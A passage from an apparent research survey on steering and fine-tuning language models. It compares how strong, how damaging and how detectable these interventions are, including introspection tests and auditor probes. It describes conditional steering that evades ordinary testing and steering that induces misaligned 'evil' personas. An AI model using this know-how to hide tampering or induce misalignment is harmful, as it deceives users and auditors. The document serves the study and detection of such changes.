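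Some models show no ability to tell that their activations have been changed. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered activations in eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their answers had an AUC of 0.5007, practically the same as guessing. A linear probe trained on the activations detected the same interventions with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in the two models with calibrated doses. These models were smaller than Gemma 3 27B and the interventions were different, which may explain the contrast in results. For an operator who can read activations, a probe looks more dependable than the model's own answer.

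### Noticing without knowing what changed

Models are worse at identifying a change than at noticing one. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) conclude in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models can detect that something unusual happened without reliably identifying it. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tests models that also process images. In its best setting, a model detected 45% of new concepts but correctly named only 33% as injected thoughts.

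Models also confuse where a change was made. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish prompts from injections. In the experiments by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, a prompt that wrongly described the intervention as fine-tuning worked about as well as a correct description. When the explanatory document was included, the wrong description did better, with 84% accuracy compared with 70% for the correct one.

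Singh and colleagues argue that a model's reports of internal changes reflect general anomaly detection rather than introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that noticing an internal change can count as introspection if the report depends on that change. This distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants to detect changes. How the experimenter asks matters more, because steering can bias a model towards answering "yes" to almost any question. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) also warns about this bias, and the mechanistic study avoids it by having the model choose among ten possible locations.

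Training a model to describe its internal state can also fail because the model learns to predict its usual state from other signals. This happened in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), where the researchers trained models to report the activation of a particular neuron. The reports were accurate on ordinary text, but when they replaced the neuron's value, the reports often didn't match the new value, especially for neurons in late layers. Including replaced values in the training fixed much of the problem.

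### Are stronger changes easier to detect?

For a single method, stronger changes are generally easier to detect. The signal-to-noise ratio grows in proportion to the multiplier, and longer LoRA training was easier for customers to detect.

Strength is a poor guide to detectability when comparing methods, because the SNR doesn't depend on how strongly later layers respond to the vector. In the two-direction example, suppose each unit of shift raises the target behaviour by 1 in the narrow direction and by 3 in the wide one. At α = 1, a vector of length 4 raises the behaviour by 4 with an SNR of 2 in the narrow direction, and by 12 with an SNR of 0.5 in the wide one.

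With real interventions too, a bigger change in behaviour isn't always easier to detect. Broad chat training turns a text predictor into an assistant, yet the Activation Difference Lens finds almost no trace of it. The same method easily reveals training on a few false facts. Storing each weight in 4 bits isn't meant to change behaviour, but a customer with a trusted copy can often detect it.

### Do quiet side effects leave quiet traces?

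The traces a customer can detect are often side effects of the change. Border inputs, for example, are short strings unrelated to the purpose of the change, so any shift in the answers to them is a side effect. The KL divergence on such prompts also limits how fast she can detect the change. Stein's lemma implies that, as answers accumulate, each further independent answer multiplies her chance of missing the change by about e^(−KL(P₀‖P₁)). In the earlier yes-or-no example, where the divergence in this direction was 0.51, the factor is 0.60. With a divergence of 0.01, the factor is 0.99, and she needs roughly 460 answers to reduce the chance of a miss to 1%.

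Minder and colleagues found a similar link for auditors. They reset the changed model's activations to their original values along the direction that reveals narrow training. This raised the loss on the training text in all three models they tested. On unrelated web text, it lowered the loss in a Qwen and a Llama model, so the shift along that direction had been causing some of the damage on that text. In a Gemma model, the loss on web text rose slightly, about as much as when they reset comparison directions, so that case is unclear.

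Changes with larger effects on a model's outputs aren't easier for every observer to detect. Doubling all the entries of W_u in a gated MLP and halving those of W_d leaves every output the same, but an auditor who compares the files will find about 100 million changed numbers in a single layer of Qwen3-8B. Conditional steering doesn't affect the answers to most requests, so a customer who tests with ordinary prompts may find nothing, even if the requests that trigger it get much worse answers.

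## Does acting closer to the output bring more strength and more damage?

Nearness to the output is the easiest kind of directness to test, because an experimenter can keep the method the same and change only where it acts. Intuitively, a later change should be both stronger and more damaging, because fewer layers remain to weaken it or correct its errors.

### Changing the output scores

The last place to intervene is on the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. These scores come after all five surfaces, and changing them requires no access to the weights or activations.

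An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, raise the scores of tokens that are typical of a desired style. They start from texts sorted into classes, such as news articles rewritten for elementary, intermediate and advanced readers. For each token they compute

z = (log-odds in the target class − log-odds in the other classes) / standard error.

Dividing by the standard error keeps rare tokens from getting a high z by chance. At every step, the SWAI method takes the 100 most probable next tokens, selects the 50 with the highest z and adds a bias δ of 1.5 to their scores.

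If the selected tokens had a total probability of p, the bias changes it to

p′ = p·e^δ / (p·e^δ + 1 − p).

The selected tokens' total probability rises from 20% to 53%. The ratios between probabilities stay the same within the selected group and within the rest, so no other distribution that gives the selected tokens 53% has a smaller KL divergence from the original. For a single next token, the intervention closest to the output can therefore also be the one that changes the distribution least.

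The table shows results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which was not trained to follow instructions. GeDi and DExperts also change the output scores, but take their adjustments from separately trained models. Accuracy is how often a judge model recognised the intended reading level or degree of politeness, each of which had three classes. Lower perplexity suggests more fluent text.

| Method | Reading level, accuracy | Reading level, perplexity | Politeness, accuracy | Politeness, perplexity |
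|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 37.1% | 12.0 | 56.7% | 18.6 |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 11.9 | 22.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 13.1 | 68.8% | 15.6 |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 8.9 | 77.2% | 25.9 |

GeDi, DExperts and SWAI all act on the output scores, yet their accuracy on politeness ranges from 22% to 77%, so acting there evidently doesn't guarantee strength. It doesn't consistently reduce fluency either, since SWAI's perplexity was lower than prompting's for reading level and higher for politeness. Prompting was at a disadvantage because base models follow instructions badly, so SWAI's lead over it is weak evidence of how the two would compare on chat models.

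SWAI's strength depends on choosing the right tokens. When An and colleagues used the advanced-level table to target the elementary level, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%, although the bias was the same size. Increasing the bias from 1.0 to 1.5 raised reading-level accuracy from 65% to 85%, but accuracy fell at 2.0 and 2.5.

Perplexity is a narrow test of damage. One of SWAI's published samples for elementary readers states that rainforests don't exist only in Africa, then that others exist in other parts of Africa. A small base model might have made the same error without any bias, but perplexity wouldn't reveal it in either case.

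### Steering at different depths

In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) steered three models of seven to eight billion parameters towards a different answer on calendar questions, such as what month comes four months after January. They measured how far the new answer's score rose relative to the old one's. Changing the vector at "January" worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, while changing it at the last token worked mainly in the last third.

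This is probably because attention has by then moved the relevant information to the last position, so changing the original word comes too late. The best depth therefore depends on which token the intervention changes. In the late layers, turning the last token's vector towards another answer worked without changing its length, while changing only its length had almost no effect. Haim and McNamee did not measure side effects.

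For broader behaviours, the middle layers usually work best. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, with difference-of-means vectors. The best layers were 35–52% of the way up two Llama models and a Mistral model, and 63–70% of the way up Qwen2.5 7B. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that the effective range was about 50–75% of the way up three models that also process images and sound. It also warns against choosing the layer where a probe reads the concept most accurately, because steering there could work no better than adding a random vector.

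A fair comparison of depths has to scale the vector to the residual stream, which usually grows from layer to layer. A vector of length 10 is 20% as long as a stream of length 50, but 5% as long as a stream of length 200. Raj measured side effects at seven depths, using vectors 20% as long as the stream typically is at each depth. Steering one behaviour changed the others by an average of 3.6 percentage points when the vector was added 42% of the way through the layers, and by 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths. In these models, both strength and side effects peaked near the middle.

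*Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which didn't adjust the size in this way, steered the sentiment of text from a diffusion language model at four groups of layers, using the same range of multipliers for each. The second column shows how far the share of positive texts moved between the two ends of that range.

| Layers steered | Change in positive texts, points | Range of perplexity |
|---|---|---|
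| 5–7 | 74.2 | 42–51 |
| 7–9 | 70.3 | 40–49 |
| 8–10 | 62.1 | 40–46 |
| 9–11 | 59.8 | 40–43 |

Steering closer to the output had a weaker effect and disturbed fluency less. The paper's explanation is that an early change passes through more layers, which amplify it. The same pattern could also appear if the steering change was smaller relative to the activations in later layers.

The same doubt applies to *CLaS-Bench* (2026), which steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. A multiplier of 1 was enough in early layers, while layer 20 needed about 5. Strong steering severely damaged the output's coherence when applied in early layers but not in late ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) reports the opposite. Its text was fluent after steering at layers 5 and 10 but degraded at layers 15 and 20. The paper's evidence for this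 finding carries less weight because it consists of example outputs.

Steering too early can also fail because later layers undo it. In *Stories in Space* (2026), a change made at one early layer disappeared within a few layers, but steering across a range of layers changed the output. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) likewise reports that limiting activations across 8 or 16 neighbouring layers at middle to late depths gave the best balance of safety and ability.

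The way prompts affect activations may help explain why steering works well at middle layers. *Steer Like the LLM* measured how much each layer adds to a prompt's effect on the activations. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier researchers had chosen for steering was the last one with a large contribution, or the one just after it. A vector added there enters after the model has mostly turned an instruction into an internal state, while there are still layers left to use that state.

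Detection doesn't improve steadily towards the output either. In a separate test, Rivera and Africa trained models to detect vectors injected at different depths. Llama 3 8B detected 35% of injections at both a quarter and half of its depth, 88% at two thirds and 77% at five sixths. Gemma 2 9B detected at least 95% at the three later depths, but when trained at a quarter of its depth, it always reported an injection.

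### Training different blocks of layers

Training a model to give bad advice on one subject can make it give bad advice on others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, used this spread to test where fine-tuning should act. They trained five models on unsafe medical or sports advice and measured unsafe answers on the trained subject (p_in) and on other subjects (p_out). The two rates approximately followed

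Φ⁻¹(p_out) = a + b·Φ⁻¹(p_in).

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope b measures how quickly the behaviour spreads as it gets stronger on the trained subject. For models with all layers trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, one line fitted all five models with an R² of 0.97.

They then trained only the first three layers or only the last three. For medical advice and home repairs, the slope was 0.63 for the first three and 0.37 for the last three. Suppose both lines start at the point where 50% of medical answers and 20% of repair answers are unsafe. When 90% of medical answers are unsafe, the share of unsafe repair answers is 49% on the line for the first three layers and 36% on the line for the last three.

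Comparing slopes can mislead when the starting points differ, so Mukherjee and colleagues also paired runs with nearly equal rates on the trained subject. Across 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers caused less spread in 63% of cases, by a median of only 2 points. In the 376 comparisons where at least half the answers on the trained subject were unsafe, it did so in 94% of cases, by a median of 28 points. At similar strength, the change closer to the output had the smaller side effect, mainly when the behaviour was strong.

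The pattern did not hold for sycophancy, which spread almost completely whichever layers were trained. Useful learning was also affected. When Qwen2.5 14B was trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, gains from training later layers carried over less to other kinds of text. The experiments measured how far a behaviour spread but did not test general knowledge or mathematics.

The number of trained parameters mattered much less than their location. In Qwen2.5 14B, the slopes for LoRAs of rank 1 to 256 stayed within 0.13 of those for full-parameter training. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28 compared with training all layers.

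By contrast, steering to add the unsafe behaviour produced the most unsafe answers at the middle layers of Qwen2.5 14B, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The slopes were noisy because early and late steering produced few unsafe answers, so a weak trend could have gone unnoticed.

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason for the difference. The researchers copied small groups of weights from an instruction-trained model into its base version and checked which ones restored an internal signal for following instructions. Weights in early layers supplied much of the signal, middle layers gathered it, and later layers turned it into text. The best place to write a behaviour into the weights may therefore differ from the best place to steer it. However, the test can't find sources after the layer where the signal was measured, so its design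 partly favours early weights.

### One feature against fine-tuning

A smaller change can also have a stronger effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B along the direction of a single sparse autoencoder feature, at the middle of the model. This feature normally responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant. Steering it made 62% of answers both misaligned and coherent, compared with at most 35% after LoRA fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice.

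The two figures come from different searches. The 62% is the best result from 29 hand-picked features, each tested at several strengths, with at most 10% incoherent answers. The 35% is the best of three fine-tuned models, one each for medical, legal and security advice, all trained with the same fixed settings. Each figure is based on 240 answers, 30 to each of eight questions. If those answers are independent, the random error is about three points, so chance in selecting the best result is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But a similar search over learning rates and training lengths might have made fine-tuning stronger.

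The methods also had different targets. Vetter and colleagues chose the steering strength that caused the most misalignment on the test questions. The fine-tuned models learned to give bad advice on one subject, and their misalignment on the test was a side effect.

On Gemma 2 9B, steering also did better, with 35.0% against 27.5% for fine-tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B, the result depends on whether incoherent answers are limited to 10%. Steering reached 24.6%, while fine-tuning reached 22.9% with that limit and 27.1% without it. On Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning was stronger, at 21% or more against 16% for steering.

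The comparison still shows that a strong effect doesn't require many adjustable numbers. The autoencoder has about 262,000 features, so picking one takes 18 bits of information, about the same as picking a token from a large vocabulary. Fort's experiments with input vectors had already shown that much of a vector's capacity doesn't translate into control over the model. In the three smaller models, features picked at random from those that fine-tuning had shifted most produced almost no coherent misalignment, so nearly all the strength came from choosing the right direction.

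### Three rival predictors

If nearness to the output doesn't predict damage, something else might. One candidate is the *output shift*, measured by KL divergence. *TMS* (2026) proves that it limits the damage on any test scored from 0 to 1:

change in average score ≤ average of √(2·KL).

The KL divergence here is between the two models' answers to the test's own prompts. The inequality behind the proof gives a tighter limit, √(KL/2). With a divergence of 0.02, the average score can change by at most 10 points, and with a divergence of 2 or more, the limit allows any change. Divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so 0.01 per token reaches 2 after 200 tokens. The guarantee is therefore useful only for short answers or very small changes.

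The KL law from fine-tuning fits this candidate, but it uses divergence on the new task, which the theorem doesn't cover. That may be why Padmanabhan and colleagues found cases where models that diverged more forgot less. Output shift also predicts strength poorly. Raj compared steering vectors with random vectors that caused the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. The steering vectors raised the probability of the target answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while the random ones barely changed it.

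Another candidate is the *relative size* of the internal change. The formula for detecting a steering vector and the relative change that Ren and colleagues calculated for edited models both divide a change by the natural spread in its direction. Suppose a steering vector αv changes the activations by c_k along each main direction of variation, where the normal spread is s_k. Then

SNR² = α²·vᵀΣ⁻¹v = Σ (c_k / s_k)²,

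where the Σ on the right means a sum over the directions. The signal-to-noise ratio is thus the combined size of all the relative changes. With spreads of 2 and 8, a vector that adds 2.83 in each direction has relative changes of 1.41 and 0.35, which combine to 1.46.

ROME's editing formula has a related term. The average squared disturbance that an edit causes on ordinary text is

‖v* − Wk*‖² / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*),

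where C describes the spread of ordinary keys. Here a large value in the denominator is good, because an edit tied to an unusual key disturbs ordinary text less. In the detection formula, an unusual direction makes the change easier to notice. The two formulas describe different vectors in the model, and the link between them is an inference from the algebra that no experiment has tested. It suggests that an intervention could be easy to detect because it is unusual, and do little damage for the same reason.

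Raj's results support a simpler measure of relative size, the vector's length divided by the typical length of the residual stream. Across 56 steering conditions, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the loss in predicting ordinary text. The editing method MEND doesn't fit this pattern, because it changed activations least in relative terms but collapsed first. Relative size is also a poor predictor of strength, since random vectors of the same length barely changed the target behaviour.

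The remaining candidate is *selectivity*, meaning how few tokens and inputs an intervention affects. If a change affects 5% of requests and lowers the score by 20 points on each, the average loss is one point. Steering only the relevant tokens at a single layer gave stronger effects at equal coherence, which is consistent with this idea. Prompts are selective too. *Steer Like the LLM* found that in some layers they changed almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question.

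Fact editing doesn't fit so well, because ROME edits that each target a single subject can together destroy a model's mathematical ability. An experimenter has to measure which inputs an intervention affects, since it may affect many more than intended.

Output shift has the best theoretical support for predicting damage, but measuring it on the test's own prompts requires running the changed model on them, which is closer to measuring the damage than predicting it. Relative size takes less compute to measure and is useful for comparing doses of one method. Selectivity can help locate the damage, but it doesn't show how bad the damage will be. For strength, the direction of the change matters more than any of these three measures.

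### The missing experiment

Yang and colleagues came closest to comparing all the surfaces, but they did not include soft prompts or test detectability. A fuller experiment would produce one behaviour, such as formal writing, in one model through all five surfaces. The soft prompt, steering vector, LoRA and full fine-tuning should be trained on the same examples with the same objective, because a change of objective can affect the results more than a change of surface. The prompt writer should see the same examples and write several versions, from mild to insistent.

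Experimenters should test each method at several settings so that they can compare side effects at equal strength. Judges should score freely written answers. In Raj's tests with two answer choices, steering could raise or lower hallucination, but in open-ended answers, steering in either direction raised it slightly.

Researchers should then give every changed model the same tests of knowledge, mathematics, safety and unrelated behaviours, using questions that played no part in choosing the settings. The range of tests must be wide because, in Raj's results, steering settings chosen to lower scores on three exams by no more than three points lowered accuracy on school mathematics by an average of 10 points. That mathematics test had only 64 questions, and most of the individual losses were not statistically significant. An 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference near 50% accuracy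 would require about 4,400 independent questions per model, or fewer if the analysis compares answers question by question.

A customer, an operator, an auditor and the changed model itself should each examine every version. Setting every observer's false-alarm rate at 5% would make their detection rates comparable.

To separate the effect of nearness to the output from other possible causes of damage, the experimenter would also steer at early, middle and late layers with the same relative size, and train LoRAs in matching blocks. For every version she would record the output shift, the relative size of the internal change, and the share of tokens and requests affected. If nearness itself matters, late changes should do more damage than early ones even when strength and these three measurements are equal. If damage depends only on output shift, a prompt and a late steering vector with the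 same KL divergence on the exam questions should lower the model's score by about the same number of points.
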